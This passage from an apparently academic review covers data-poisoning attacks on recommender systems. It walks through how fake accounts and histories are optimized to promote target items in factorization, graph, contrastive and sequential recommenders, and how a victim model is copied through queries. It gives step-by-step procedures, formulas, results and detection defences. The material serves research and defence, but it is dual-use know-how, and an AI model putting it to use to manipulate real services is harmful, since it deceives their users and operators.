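The advantage also sometimes shrank when the attack was transferred to other models. On MovieLens-100K it was 0.94 percentage points against the factorization model but only about 0.2 against each of the two unfamiliar models. On MovieLens-1M it was at least as large against the unfamiliar models as against the factorization model. All the gains are small in absolute terms. With 9 fake accounts, unrolled training got the factorization model to recommend a target to about 11 more people. The high starting values on MovieLens-100K suggest that some of the five sampled targets were already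 popular. Newer methods, such as the one by Xie and colleagues, try to improve transfer directly.

### Reading fake profiles off a compromised model

Huang and colleagues designed their attack from the start for neural matrix factorization (NeuMF), a version of NCF that keeps two embeddings for every user and two for every item. One user embedding and one item embedding go into a factorization part, which multiplies them. The other two go into a multilayer perceptron, a stack of network layers that can learn relationships a product cannot express. A final layer combines the two outputs into one score between 0 and 1. The model trains on yes-or-no data, so they turned every star rating into a 1 and every empty cell into a 0.

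Like other attackers, they need a smooth replacement for the hit ratio. For a genuine user u with recommendation list L_u and a target t, they use

$$\ell_u=\max\Big\{\min_{i\in L_u}\log\hat y_{ui}-\log\hat y_{ut},\;-\kappa\Big\}$$

The first part compares the target with the last item on the list, which it has to displace. If that item scores 0.6 and the target 0.3, the loss is 0.69. If the target's score rises to 0.55, the loss falls to 0.09. With κ = 0, the loss stops at zero once the target has made the list, so the attack stops optimizing for that user. The experiments used κ = 1, so the loss keeps falling until the target scores about 2.7 times as much as the last item, which adds a safety margin. The sum of ℓ_u over all genuine users who haven't rated the target replaces the hit ratio.

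Finding the fake data that minimize this sum would again mean differentiating through training. Huang and colleagues reverse the question. They ask what the recommender would look like after a successful attack, and which fake user would fit into it. The answer comes from what they call a poison model, which has the same structure as the victim and trains on

$$L_{\text{train}}+\lambda\Big(\|\hat{\mathbf y}_v\|^2+\eta\sum_u \ell_u\Big)$$

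The first part keeps the model accurate on real data, and the sum over ℓ_u pulls it towards recommending the target. The vector ŷ_v contains the model's own predictions for the fake user v. It stands in for the ratings that the attacker has not chosen yet, and the squared term keeps those predictions small. The attack then builds its fake users one at a time:

1. Register a fake user whose only rating is the maximum for the target.
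2. Train the poison model in the ordinary way on the genuine data and all fake users so far.
3. Continue training with the attack terms switched on.
4. Take the model's predicted scores for the new fake user, multiply each by that item's selection weight, and choose the n items with the highest results as fillers.
5. Multiply the selection weights of the chosen items by a constant δ below 1.
6. Draw a rating for each filler from a normal distribution fitted to that item's genuine ratings.

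Step 4 relies on a trained recommender giving high scores to items the user has rated. If the compromised model predicts that the fake user would like certain films, then an account that rated those films is consistent with that model. But adding the account won't necessarily produce the compromised model, because step 3 changes all the parameters without limiting the changes to those one more account could cause. The support for the method is therefore empirical.

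Step 5 prevents the fake users from all choosing the same fillers. This variety links the target to more of the catalogue and makes the accounts look less alike. On MovieLens-100K, with δ = 0.9 and 47 fake users, no filler item appeared in more than 13 profiles. On the sparser Last.fm data, with δ = 0.3, no filler appeared in more than two. The attack on MovieLens-100K worked best with 20 fillers per account and weakened with more, perhaps because the additional items compete with the target for places on the list.

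The procedure needs only one round of training per fake user. On MovieLens-1M even this was slow, so Huang and colleagues generated five fake users per round.

### Results on three datasets

The test data were MovieLens-100K, MovieLens-1M with 6,040 users, and a set of music records from Last.fm reduced to 701 users and 1,594 artists. The attacker knew the victim's structure, settings and training data. Each fake user had 30 fillers. With 5% fake users, HR@10 in percent was as follows, where "unpopular" targets had fewer than 6, 10 or 12 ratings depending on the dataset:

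| Attack | ML-100K, random target | ML-100K, unpopular | Last.fm, random target | Last.fm, unpopular | ML-1M, random target | ML-1M, unpopular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Random | 0.78 | 0.25 | 2.16 | 1.18 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Bandwagon | 0.81 | 0.24 | 1.76 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.90 | 0.33 | 2.10 | 1.18 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Poison model | 1.51 | 2.06 | 2.43 | 1.61 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

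The poison model had the highest hit ratio in every test. Its lead was largest for unpopular films on MovieLens-100K, where its hit ratio was six times that of the next best attack. For random targets on Last.fm, it beat the random attack by 0.27 percentage points, or about two users out of 701. Fake profiles fitted to a factorization model by gradient ascent did no better than profiles built with simple rules on two of the three datasets, so optimizing against the wrong type of model can give no advantage.

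These results look modest when counted in users. On MovieLens-100K, 47 fake accounts got a random target recommended to about 12 more users. On MovieLens-1M, 302 fake accounts got it recommended to about 50 more. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues described earlier, about 58 accounts put an item on about 2,600 recommendation lists from a factorization model trained on Yelp's star ratings. The different datasets explain some of that gap, but the type of feedback probably matters too. A model that fits only the ratings present can predict high ratings for an obscure item from a few top ratings. If the model instead counts empty cells as zeros, it also fits a zero for every genuine user who never interacted with the target, which lowers the target's predicted score.

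The outcome also depended heavily on which item the attacker promoted. For random targets on MovieLens-100K at an attack size of 5%, the average across the ten items was 1.51, with a standard deviation of 1.22 percentage points. At an attack size of 0.5%, or about five accounts, the average hit ratio rose only from 0.25% to 0.34%, though nine of the ten targets gained.

Much of the effect comes from the fake users rating the target item. Huang and colleagues tested a version in which fake users did not automatically rate the target, and each attack's own rule chose all the items they rated. At a 5% attack size, the hit ratio of the poison-model attack fell from 1.51% to 0.64%, and the other attacks had no measurable effect. The filler items thus have some effect of their own, but only when the attacker selects them by optimization.

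### Less knowledge, and a detector

Huang and colleagues limited the attacker's data in two ways on MovieLens-1M. Their attack's hit ratio for random targets fell from 0.99% to 0.92% when the attacker saw only 30% of the ratings, and to 0.91% when the attacker saw all the ratings of only some users. Gradient ascent, which is also an optimized attack, dropped much more, to 0.40% and 0.35%. Both figures are well below the 0.69% of the random attack, which needs hardly any data.

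To test the attack on an unknown architecture, they changed the number of perceptron layers in the victim model and kept the same fake users. With 5% fake users on MovieLens-100K, the hit ratio barely changed, at 1.50%. On Last.fm, the attack also remained the strongest with 3% and 5% fake users. With 1%, however, it came last for random targets, at 0.22% against 0.24% for the random attack. The test was also mild, because the victim was still a NeuMF model trained on the data the attacker held. Tang and colleagues tested transfer from one type of model to another, which is closer to what an outsider would face.

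The detector worked in two stages. First, a classifier flagged suspicious accounts using features of their ratings, such as how far they deviate from the average ratings of the same items. Huang and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each attack, using 300 genuine and 300 fake users. The second stage treated any item with more than four top ratings from the suspicious accounts as a likely target, and deleted the suspicious accounts that had given those ratings. The features require star ratings, so the test covered only MovieLens-100K.

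Between 23 and 38% of the poison model's fake users got past the detector, compared with at most 6% of those from the other attacks. Because the poison model's fake users were better camouflaged, the detector built for this attack also wrongly flagged about 13% of the genuine users, or some 120 people. Few services would accept that many mistaken deletions. Detection still removed most of the attack's effect. At an attack size of 5%, it cut the hit ratio from 1.51% to 0.67%. At 0.5% and 1%, the hit ratio was no higher than for the simplest attacks, so the attack keeps its advantage under detection only when the attacker has many accounts.

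### Users who are hard to sway

An attacker with few fake accounts has to choose which users' recommendation lists to aim at. Li, Di and Chen argue that earlier attacks direct most of their effort at users who are unlikely ever to be recommended the target item, and that what success these attacks have is limited to one group of similar users.

To show the first problem, they trained a factorization model on MovieLens-100K and grouped the genuine users by how high the target already ranked for them. The target was in the top third of the catalogue for "easy" users, the middle third for "medium" users and the bottom third for "difficult" users. They then ran the attack by Tang and colleagues with 1% fake users and measured how much each group contributed to the gradient. Difficult users contributed the most and easy users the least. But the hit ratio on lists of fifty hardly rose among difficult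 and medium users, and it rose unsteadily among easy users.

Easy users get no priority because the attack's loss weights all users almost equally. Its slope with respect to the target's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the target's probability for that user. A user with p = 0.2 would get a weight of 0.8, and a user with p = 0.001 would get 0.999. With more than a thousand items and scores between 0 and 1, p is tiny for everyone, so the weights barely differ. The extra gradient from difficult users therefore probably comes from how strongly fake clicks move their scores. These users would then be hard to win because the target starts so far from their recommendation lists, even if their scores respond well.

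Li, Di and Chen report the same pattern for the list-based attack by Fang and colleagues. This is surprising because that attack's loss is almost flat for users whose listed items score far above the target. However, the steepness of the loss depends on the scale of the scores, and the effect could disappear on another model.

Their remedy changes the loss. For a user who does not yet have the target on the list, the attacker maximizes

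$$-\log(1-b_1\hat s_u)$$

where ŝ_u is the surrogate's score for the target and b₁ a positive constant with b₁ŝ_u below 1. The slope, b₁/(1 − b₁ŝ_u), grows with the score. With b₁ = 1, a user at 0.8 has a weight of 5 and a user at 0.1 a weight of 1.1. Once the target is on the list, the user's weight drops to zero.

The second problem showed up when they used 5% fake users and divided the genuine users into three communities by taste. The fake users gathered in one community, and the hit ratio rose there while the other two stayed nearly the same. Similar people pull the gradient in similar directions, so a large community can outvote the rest. Li, Di and Chen therefore add a second objective:

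$$\sigma\big(b_2(\hat s_u-\hat s_u^{0}-c)\big)$$

In this formula, ŝ_u⁰ is the score before the attack, c is the smallest change among all genuine users, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Subtracting c puts the least affected user at the steepest point of the curve. Everyone else lies further along, where it flattens, so the next update favours users whose scores the attack has changed least. The two objectives conflict to some extent, since a user can be both unaffected and difficult, and another constant sets the balance between them. The attacker optimizes the combination with the unrolled gradient of Tang and colleagues and converts the fractional clicks back into whole ones after each update.

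On MovieLens-100K with 1% fake users, the combined attack achieved an HR@10 of 12.20% against the factorization model, compared with 10.17% for the original unrolled attack. The difficulty objective alone gave 11.45% and the diversity objective alone 10.78%, so most of the improvement came from concentrating on easy users. Against NCF, the combined attack's 9 fake accounts reached about 40 additional people, compared with 13 for the original attack. On MovieLens-1M, the combined attack achieved 2.33% against NCF and the original 2.24%, a difference of about five people among 6,040. These figures are averages over five runs, reported without a measure of spread. Li, Di and Chen also tuned the constants of their own attack but left the other attacks at their default settings.

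## Poisoning recommenders built on graphs

A user-item matrix is also a graph in which each user and item is a node and each rating or click is an edge. The graph is bipartite, meaning each edge joins a user to an item. A fake user adds a node, and its filler items create paths from genuine users to the target item.

### Scoring items with a random walk

Some graph recommenders have no embeddings and no training. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, attacked one that scores items by a random walk with restart. The walk starts at the user who is to receive recommendations and follows edges at random, favouring those with higher ratings. At every step it has a fixed probability α of jumping back to that user. In the long run, the walk spends a stable share of its time at each node. The system recommends the items with the largest shares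 among those the user hasn't rated. The shares for user u solve a linear equation:

$$p_u=(1-\alpha)\,Q^\top p_u+\alpha\,e_u$$

Here Q_xy is the probability of stepping from node x to node y, and e_u is 1 for user u and 0 for every other node.

Suppose Ann has given film X a 4, and Ben has given films X and Y a 4 each. The target film T has no ratings. With α = 0.3, Ann's walk spends 5.7% of its time at Y and none at T, so the system recommends Y to her. Now a fake user gives X a 4 and T a 5. When the walk doesn't restart, it moves from X to the fake user with probability 1/3, and from the fake user to T with probability 5/9. T's share rises to 4.2% and Y's falls to 3.6%, so the system now recommends T to Ann.

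The choice of filler item decides the outcome. If the fake user had rated Y instead of X, Ann's walk would reach the fake user only through Ben. T would get 1.1%, and Y would stay ahead with 5.8%.

A popular filler item is close to more genuine users than an obscure one, but it diverts less of each user's walk. If X had 100 raters, only about one in a hundred walks leaving it would go to the fake user.

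### Optimizing the fake user's edges

Fang and colleagues let the fake user's edge weights w take fractional values and minimize

$$\|w\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_{u\in S}\sum_{i\in L_u} g(p_{ui}-p_{ut}),\qquad 0\le w_i\le r_{\max}$$

S is the set of genuine users who haven't rated the target t, and L_u is user u's current recommendation list. The 2020 attack on matrix factorization later reused the S-shaped function g with the same width, b = 0.01.

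That width has a different effect here. With α = 0.3, the items together take up 41% of a walk, so the average film on MovieLens-100K has a share of about 0.02%. Differences between films are therefore probably much smaller than b, and g is almost a straight line over such a narrow range. A user for whom the target ranks far down then counts about as much as one for whom it nearly makes the list.

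To get the gradient, the attacker differentiates the equation for the walk:

$$\frac{\partial p_u}{\partial w_i}=(1-\alpha)\frac{\partial Q^\top}{\partial w_i}\,p_u+(1-\alpha)\,Q^\top\frac{\partial p_u}{\partial w_i}$$

The first term is the immediate effect of changing a rating. A higher rating for filler i makes the walk more likely to move from i to the fake user, but also more likely to return from the fake user to i instead of continuing to the target. The second term carries this change through the rest of the graph. The unknown derivative appears on both sides of the equation, so the attacker solves for it by repeated substitution, much as the recommender computes p_u. Because there is no training to differentiate through, the attacker needs neither unrolling nor the approximation that holds genuine users' factors fixed. However, the calculation covers every genuine user and every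 possible filler item.

The attack adds fake users one at a time, using the same procedure as the 2020 attack. It uses each optimization only to choose one fake user's filler items, then starts the next optimization from the graph that includes that user.

### What the random-walk attack achieved

Fang and colleagues tested the attack on MovieLens-100K and on Amazon Instant Video, which has 5,073 users and 10,843 items. The attacker knew the algorithm and the value of α, and each fake user had ten filler items. HR@10 in percent, averaged over ten target items, was as follows. "Unpopular" targets had at most five ratings, and the percentages in the headings are the numbers of fake users relative to genuine ones:

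| Attack | MovieLens, random target, 1% | MovieLens, random target, 5% | MovieLens, unpopular, 1% | Video, random target, 1% | Video, random target, 5% | Video, unpopular, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Random | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0 | 3.77 | 26.92 | 3.17 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0 | 3.97 | 27.75 | 3.23 |
| Optimized | 0.69 | 1.68 | 0.42 | 6.25 | 29.66 | 5.76 |

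The paper's headline claim, that the attack can get an item recommended to 580 times as many users, comes from the last column. The average attack, which follows a simple rule, already gives a 320-fold increase there. About 51 fake accounts reached some 290 people with the optimized attack and some 160 with the average attack. With 5% fake users, the optimized attack's advantage for random targets on the video data shrank to about two percentage points. Optimization made a larger relative difference on MovieLens, where it tripled the hit ratio at 5%, but this meant reaching 16 people instead of 5.

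Fang and colleagues suspect that the video data are easier to attack because they are sparser. The average video has fewer than five ratings, so one new edge diverts a sizeable part of the random walks that pass through it, which may be why sparsity helps the attack.

The same reasoning may explain why adding filler items lowered the hit ratio on MovieLens, since each additional filler makes the walk less likely to follow the edge to the target. On the video data, however, the hit ratio rose unevenly with more fillers.

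Optimization lost most of its benefit when Fang and colleagues submitted the same fake users to a matrix factorization model. On the video data with 1% fake users, the optimized attack reached 41.6% of users and the random attack 41.4%. At 5%, the optimized attack did slightly worse than the random one. The matrix factorization model was far easier to manipulate than the graph recommender, and almost any account that gave the target a top rating was enough to manipulate it.

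A classifier trained on labelled examples of the attack weakened the attack but did not stop it. On the video data at 1%, deleting the accounts it flagged cut the hit ratio for random targets from 6.25% to 1.97%. The classifier missed 22% of the fake users and wrongly flagged 7% of the genuine ones, or about 370 people.

### Graph neural networks

Newer graph recommenders combine the graph with learned embeddings. A common example is LightGCN, which Kapralova, Pantea and Blahovici (2023), in *LightGCN*, describe as a simplification of an earlier graph network that leaves out its non-linear functions and its transformations between layers. What remains is a weighted average of neighbours. For user u, each layer computes

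$$e_u^{(k+1)}=\sum_{v\in N_u}\frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_u|}\sqrt{|N_v|}}\,e_v^{(k)}$$

where N_u is the set of items the user has interacted with and N_v the set of users who have interacted with item v. Items are updated in the same way from their users. The starting vectors e⁽⁰⁾ are the learned parameters, and the final embedding combines the results of all layers.

In the example with Ann, one layer gives her 0.58 times X's starting vector. T receives the fake user's vector after one layer and 0.29 times X's vector, through the fake user, after two layers. The final embeddings of Ann and T therefore share a component, which raises their dot product before training has adjusted any parameter to the fake data. In the chain rule for neural recommenders, this is the direct effect of the fake clicks on predictions, and they also have an indirect effect through training.

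*Anti-FakeU* (2023) says graph neural networks are more vulnerable because this aggregation quickly spreads the effect of fake records through the system. The mechanism is real, but the evidence that it makes these models easier to attack than others is mixed. In the comparison by Li, Di and Chen described earlier, the unrolled attack raised the hit ratio less for LightGCN than for neural collaborative filtering on both datasets. However, the attack fitted its fake users to a factorization model, which may have made them more effective against the other victim models than against LightGCN.

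In *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2023) optimized an attack directly against each victim model. On data from Epinions, a consumer review site, the attack put unpopular target items on 0.95% of LightGCN's fifty-item lists and on 0.66% of the lists from a factorization model without aggregation. On data from DouBan, a Chinese review site, it put them on 0.23% of each model's lists.

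*Poisoning GNN-based Recommender Systems with Generative Surrogate-based Attacks* (Nguyen Thanh, Quach and colleagues, 2023) presents GSPAttack, which is designed for graph neural networks. It jointly trains a surrogate recommender and a generator of fake users and interactions. The generator preserves the correlations between users and items so that recommendations of everything except the target stay accurate. Nguyen Thanh and colleagues consider this as important as promoting the target, probably because a general drop in quality would alert the operator. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* that most fake-user attacks are conspicuous and damaging because they add many nodes and edges.

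Nguyen Thanh and colleagues report that GSPAttack outperformed every other attack they tested on four datasets and withstood various countermeasures. Its advantage was less consistent when Wang and colleagues ran it against LightGCN with 1% fake users. On Epinions, its hit ratio on lists of fifty was 0.93%, more than twice that of the random attack, but on MovieLens-1M the hit ratio was 0.20% for both attacks.

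### Contrastive learning and evenly spread embeddings

Many recent graph recommenders add a second training task called contrastive learning. The system makes two slightly different versions, or views, of the data, for example by deleting random edges from the graph or adding noise to the embeddings. It then trains the model to recognize that two views of the same node belong together. The usual loss, InfoNCE, is

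$$L_{cl}=-\sum_p\log\frac{\exp(z_p'\cdot z_p''/\tau)}{\sum_n\exp(z_p'\cdot z_n''/\tau)}$$

where z′ and z″ are a node's embeddings in the two views, scaled to length one, and τ is a constant. The numerator rewards agreement between the two views of node p. The denominator penalizes similarity between p and every other node, so training pushes all the nodes apart. The recommender minimizes this loss, multiplied by a small weight, together with its ordinary training loss.

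Wang and colleagues argue that this repulsion helps an attacker. Ordinary training pulls users towards the items they interacted with and away from sampled items they didn't. Popular items have far more interactions, so they end up clustered with the users, while unpopular items end up far away. Contrastive learning breaks up these clusters. This is considered a benefit because it gives unpopular items a fairer chance, but it also helps promotion attacks, which typically target unpopular items. If the last place on a user's list requires a score of 0.9 and the target has 0.1, the attacker has to close a gap of 0.8. If spreading the embeddings changes the scores to 0.6 and 0.3, the gap is only 0.3.

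They support the argument with a bound on the contrastive loss for N nodes:

$$L_{cl}<N\max_j\sigma_j'\sigma_j''-\sum_j\sigma_j'\sigma_j''+N\log N$$

The singular values σ measure how far the embeddings extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. If the two views coincide, the squares of the singular values add up to N, because every embedding has length one. The bound is then lowest when all singular values are equal, which means that the embeddings spread evenly in all directions. This doesn't prove that contrastive training spreads them evenly, because Wang and colleagues treat minimizing the bound as equivalent to minimizing the loss, which doesn't follow in general, and assume that both views have the same singular vectors. Their measurements do agree with the argument, since the singular values fell off less sharply in the contrastive models than in LightGCN.

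Their attack, CLeaR, tries to increase the spread of the embeddings. It alternates between training the recommender and adjusting the fake users' clicks to maximize two objectives. The rank objective raises the target's score relative to the last item on each user's list. The dispersion objective reduces how much of the embedding table lies along its dominant direction. To avoid a full decomposition at every step, CLeaR estimates that direction by multiplying a random vector by ZᵀZ, where Z is the embedding table.

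The experiments compared LightGCN with four contrastive recommenders. The attacker had full knowledge of the victim, added 1% fake users and promoted ten unpopular items. HR@50 in percent was:

| Victim | DouBan, random attack | DouBan, CLeaR | Epinions, random attack | Epinions, CLeaR | MovieLens-1M, random attack | MovieLens-1M, CLeaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
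| SSL4Rec | 0.19 | 1.81 | 0.82 | 5.56 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| SGL | 0.38 | 1.01 | 1.51 | 4.15 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| SimGCL | 0.58 | 1.59 | 1.17 | 3.42 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| XSimGCL | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 4.70 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Every contrastive model had a higher hit ratio than LightGCN in every column, even under the random attack, which does not use the contrastive loss. The size of the effect varied greatly. On Epinions, which has 75,887 users, about 760 fake accounts reached about 4,200 people through SSL4Rec and 720 through LightGCN. On MovieLens-1M, even the highest hit ratio in the table is below the 1.4% the target would get if the system filled its lists at random. The paper also gives a second, lower figure of 0.99% for CLeaR against SimGCL on DouBan.

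Wang and colleagues tested the two objectives separately on DouBan and Epinions. Adding dispersion to the rank objective improved the attack on all four contrastive models, for example from 3.01% to 4.70% against XSimGCL on Epinions. This supports the proposed mechanism. The dispersion objective alone achieved 0.94% to 2.45% on Epinions, not far from the random attack's 0.82% to 1.61%. Spreading the embeddings thus seems to make promotion easier but to have little effect by itself.

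### A defence that discounts suspicious neighbours

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-GRS*, found an even larger difference between contrastive and ordinary models. With 5% fake users on MovieLens-1M, CLeaR achieved an HR@50 of 0.29% against LightGCN and between 3.7% and 9.5% against the four contrastive recommenders. They ran the attacks with a software toolkit from Wang and colleagues' group, so this confirmation is only partly independent.

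Their defence uses a difference they observed in training. Under all nine attacks they examined on DouBan, the training loss fell faster for fake users than for genuine ones, perhaps because fake users resemble one another. Deleting the users with the lowest loss isn't enough, since some fake users remain and many genuine ones disappear. In one test, the lowest 0.5% were all fake, but 35% of the lowest tenth were genuine. Trust-GRS therefore uses the clearest cases to find the target items:

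1. Train the recommender for five epochs, or passes through the data, and select the 0.5% of users with the lowest loss.
2. Build a graph of these users and their items, and score the items with a version of PageRank, an algorithm that ranks nodes by their links. Items linked to many of the selected users get a high probability of being targets.
3. Give every user in the full dataset a probability of being fake, equal to the average probability of the items that user interacted with.
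4. Retrain the recommender, giving suspicious neighbours less weight in the aggregation and adjusting the distances in the contrastive loss.

With a suitable threshold for treating an item as fake, the defence returned the target items' HR@50 to its pre-attack value of zero under all twelve attacks on LightGCN. It did the same for the contrastive models. Against CLeaR on XSimGCL with MovieLens-1M, changing only the aggregation cut the hit ratio from 9.0% to 1.7%, and changing only the contrastive loss cut it to 0.09%. The defence from *Anti-FakeU*, which addresses only aggregation, left the hit ratio at 9.1%.

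A lower threshold catches fake users who look more genuine, but it also discounts more real data, and recommendation quality under CLeaR fell by as much as 31%. A new item that suddenly attracts many similar genuine users could also look like a target.

Mu and colleagues also tested only attacks designed without this defence in mind. An attacker who knew of it could look for fake users whose loss falls no faster than that of genuine users. Mu and colleagues propose smoothing out such differences to make attacks stealthier.

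## Poisoning recommenders that predict the next item

The recommenders discussed so far treat a user's history as an unordered set of items. A sequential recommender reads the history in order and predicts the next item. A session-based recommender does the same with a single visit.

Three models appear often in the attack literature. GRU4Rec processes a session with a recurrent neural network, which updates a running summary after every item. SASRec uses self-attention, a mechanism also used in language models, to weigh the earlier items when it predicts the next one. BERT4Rec has a similar design but is trained to predict hidden items anywhere in the history from the items on both sides.

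### Why order matters to the attacker

Suppose a fake user buys a tent, a sleeping bag, a stove, a lantern and finally the target item, a mug. A model such as SASRec learns from each beginning of this history, paired with the item that follows:

1. tent → sleeping bag
2. tent, sleeping bag → stove
3. tent, sleeping bag, stove → lantern
4. tent, sleeping bag, stove, lantern → mug

Only the fourth example promotes the mug. If the fake user buys the mug first, the mug is never the item the model is trained to predict, and the first example trains the model to recommend tents to people who have bought mugs. Matrix factorization ignores the order of purchases, so both histories produce the same row of the matrix.

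The target's position also affects who sees it. If the model relies mainly on the latest item, the history above promotes the mug to people who have just bought a lantern. To reach people who have just bought a tent, the fake user has to buy the mug right after the tent. If the service records repeated interactions, the history mug, tent, mug, stove, mug makes the mug the right answer in two of the four training examples. Position probably matters less for BERT4Rec, because its training can hide the mug at any point in the history.

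Attacks fitted to unordered data seem to lose their advantage against recommenders that predict the next item. In *LoRec*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran several attacks against SASRec on Amazon reviews of video games, with 1% fake users and five unpopular targets. Random filler items gave an HR@50 of 0.89%, the unrolled attack by Tang and colleagues gave 0.86%, and the poison model of Huang and colleagues gave 0.46%.

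### Learning to build sequences in a simulator

*Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces LOKI, an attack that chooses the items of a fake history one at a time. It learns which items to choose through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. The attacker can see every user's full history but doesn't know the target recommender's design.

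Trial and error on the real service would take too long, because retraining can take hours or days and the attacker doesn't know when it happens. The attacker therefore simulates the service by training several recommenders on the same data and combining their rankings by a weighted vote.

Choosing among 12,101 items at every step would also make learning slow, so LOKI chooses among groups of items. One group contains the targets, another contains everything the targeted users have already chosen, and the rest are clusters of similar items. The attack then works as follows:

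1. A neural network reads the groups chosen so far and estimates the long-term reward of each possible next group.
2. LOKI usually picks the group with the highest estimate, and sometimes picks one at random to explore.
3. It draws an item from that group and adds it to the fake history.
4. It estimates how much the new history would raise the targets' scores for the targeted users, and uses this as the reward.
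5. It updates the network from stored examples of choices and rewards.

Step 4 would normally require retraining the simulator. LOKI instead uses an influence function, which Fang and colleagues used to estimate the effect of deleting a rating. LOKI estimates the effect of adding a training example, so its formula is the same but with the opposite sign.

This estimate becomes less reliable as fake users are added, as the earlier one-factor item shows. One fake user with u = 1 who rates the target 5 raises its factor by 0.7, while the formula gives 0.875. Ten such users raise it by 2.5, but the formula gives ten times 0.875, or 8.75. The estimate ignores how fake users reduce each other's effect, so it is better for comparing candidate histories than for predicting the result of a whole attack.

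Zhang, Li and colleagues tested LOKI on the Amazon Beauty dataset, which has 22,363 users. They tried to promote 20 items to 20 chosen users, with 3% fake users performing 15 actions each. They measured the display rate, the share of chosen users whose ten-item lists include a target item. Averaged over the tests, LOKI's display rate was more than eight times that of the best baseline, but the only baselines were attacks that used random or popular items as filler.

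The absolute effect was small. The display rate reached 0.055 against FPMC, which combines matrix factorization with a model of which item tends to follow which. At that rate, about 670 fake accounts put the average target item on the list of roughly one of the 20 chosen users. LOKI gained less against a factorization model that ignores order, which is consistent with LOKI exploiting sequential patterns.

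Neither victim was a deep network. Yue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, argue that LOKI can't attack recurrent networks or transformers because the matrix of second derivatives in the influence function requires too much computation. They also object to the assumption that the attacker sees all the training data.

### Copying the victim from its answers

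The attacker in the study by Yue and colleagues has no genuine data, not even the popularity of items. They can only submit a history and receive the victim's top 100 recommendations. Training a copy of a model on such answers is called model extraction.

Yue and colleagues use the victim model to generate realistic histories for their queries, since random histories lack the patterns of real ones and would make poor queries. They submit one random item, draw the next item from the recommended list, submit both, and continue until the history is long enough. The resulting histories are realistic because the victim has learned to continue histories the way genuine users do.

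The copy then trains on these histories and the lists that came back. The lists give an order but no scores, so the training loss compares items in pairs:

$$\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\max(0,\,s_{i+1}-s_i+\lambda_1)+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max(0,\,s_i^{\text{neg}}-s_i+\lambda_2)$$

Here s_i is the copy's score for the item the victim ranked i-th, and s_i^neg is its score for a randomly drawn item. The first sum trains the copy to reproduce the victim's order, and the second trains it to identify which items belong on the list. For example, if the copy scores the victim's first item 2.0 and its second 2.3, then with λ₁ = 0.5 this pair adds 0.8 to the first sum. The pair adds nothing once the first item's score is at least 0.5 higher than the second's.

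With 5,000 generated histories, when the copy had the same design as the victim, their top-ten lists for MovieLens-1M shared an average of 7.5 items for NARM (a recurrent network with attention), 6.6 for SASRec and 5.9 for BERT4Rec. On a larger and sparser version of Amazon Beauty, the overlap fell to 4.3, 3.6 and 2.9 items, respectively. When the attacker had to guess the victim's design, NARM was the best choice for the copy.

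Yue and colleagues count a whole history as one query, so their budget of 5,000 queries covers 5,000 histories. A MovieLens history has 200 items and needs a new recommendation list after nearly every one, so the copy requires about a million lists. An operator could notice that volume even if each history looks normal.

### Fitting fake histories to the copy

Yue and colleagues build each fake history by alternating target items with fillers chosen to make the target an unlikely next item. They compute how the embeddings in the history would have to change for the copy to predict the target, then pick fillers whose embeddings point away from that change. After retraining on these histories, the victim should recommend the target even where it seemed out of place. The attacker uses the copy to choose fillers but never retrains it on the fake data, so the attack doesn't solve the bilevel problem.

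The experiments used 1% fake users and promoted 25 items at a time. Yue and colleagues measured success with NDCG@10, which is 1 when the target ranks first, 0.63 when it ranks second, and 0 below tenth place. "Unpopular" items are the least popular fifth of the catalogue, and "middling" ones the three fifths above them. The scores before and after the attack were:

| Data and targets | NARM | SASRec | BERT4Rec |
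|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, middling | 0.037 → 0.053 | 0.034 → 0.067 | 0.036 → 0.048 |
| MovieLens-1M, unpopular | 0.005 → 0.016 | 0.008 → 0.032 | 0.009 → 0.017 |
| Steam, middling | 0.012 → 0.026 | 0.012 → 0.021 | 0.009 → 0.014 |
| Steam, unpopular | 0.000 → 0.004 | 0.000 → 0.004 | 0.000 → 0.004 |
| Beauty, middling | 0.023 → 0.217 | 0.030 → 0.309 | 0.027 → 0.135 |
| Beauty, unpopular | 0.002 → 0.086 | 0.009 → 0.235 | 0.002 → 0.036 |

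These scores overstate how visible the targets became, because the test ranked each target against only 100 random items instead of the whole catalogue. Ordering those 101 items at random would give an average score of 0.045. The unpopular targets on MovieLens and Steam stayed below that value even after the attack, so only the Beauty results suggest a strong effect.

SASRec was the easiest victim to poison on MovieLens and Beauty, although the copies resembled NARM more closely. A better copy might not help much, because Yue and colleagues got about the same results when they fitted the fake histories to the victim itself. They conclude that the method for generating histories may be limiting the attack.

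The alternating pattern is also easy to notice, since target items fill about half of each fake history. Yue and colleagues suggest mixing in more ordinary sequences, which would presumably weaken the attack somewhat.

### Promoting the target alongside users' favourites

*Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents DDSP, an attack meant to be less conspicuous. It assumes that the attacker can see 10% of the genuine interactions. The attacker trains a SASRec surrogate on them and needs no outputs from the victim recommender.

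Their main change is to the attacker's loss. The list-based loss of Fang and colleagues falls when the target's score rises, but also when the scores of the items already on a user's list fall. Those items are often ones the user likes, so the attack can make recommendations noticeably worse. DDSP replaces that loss with a squared difference:

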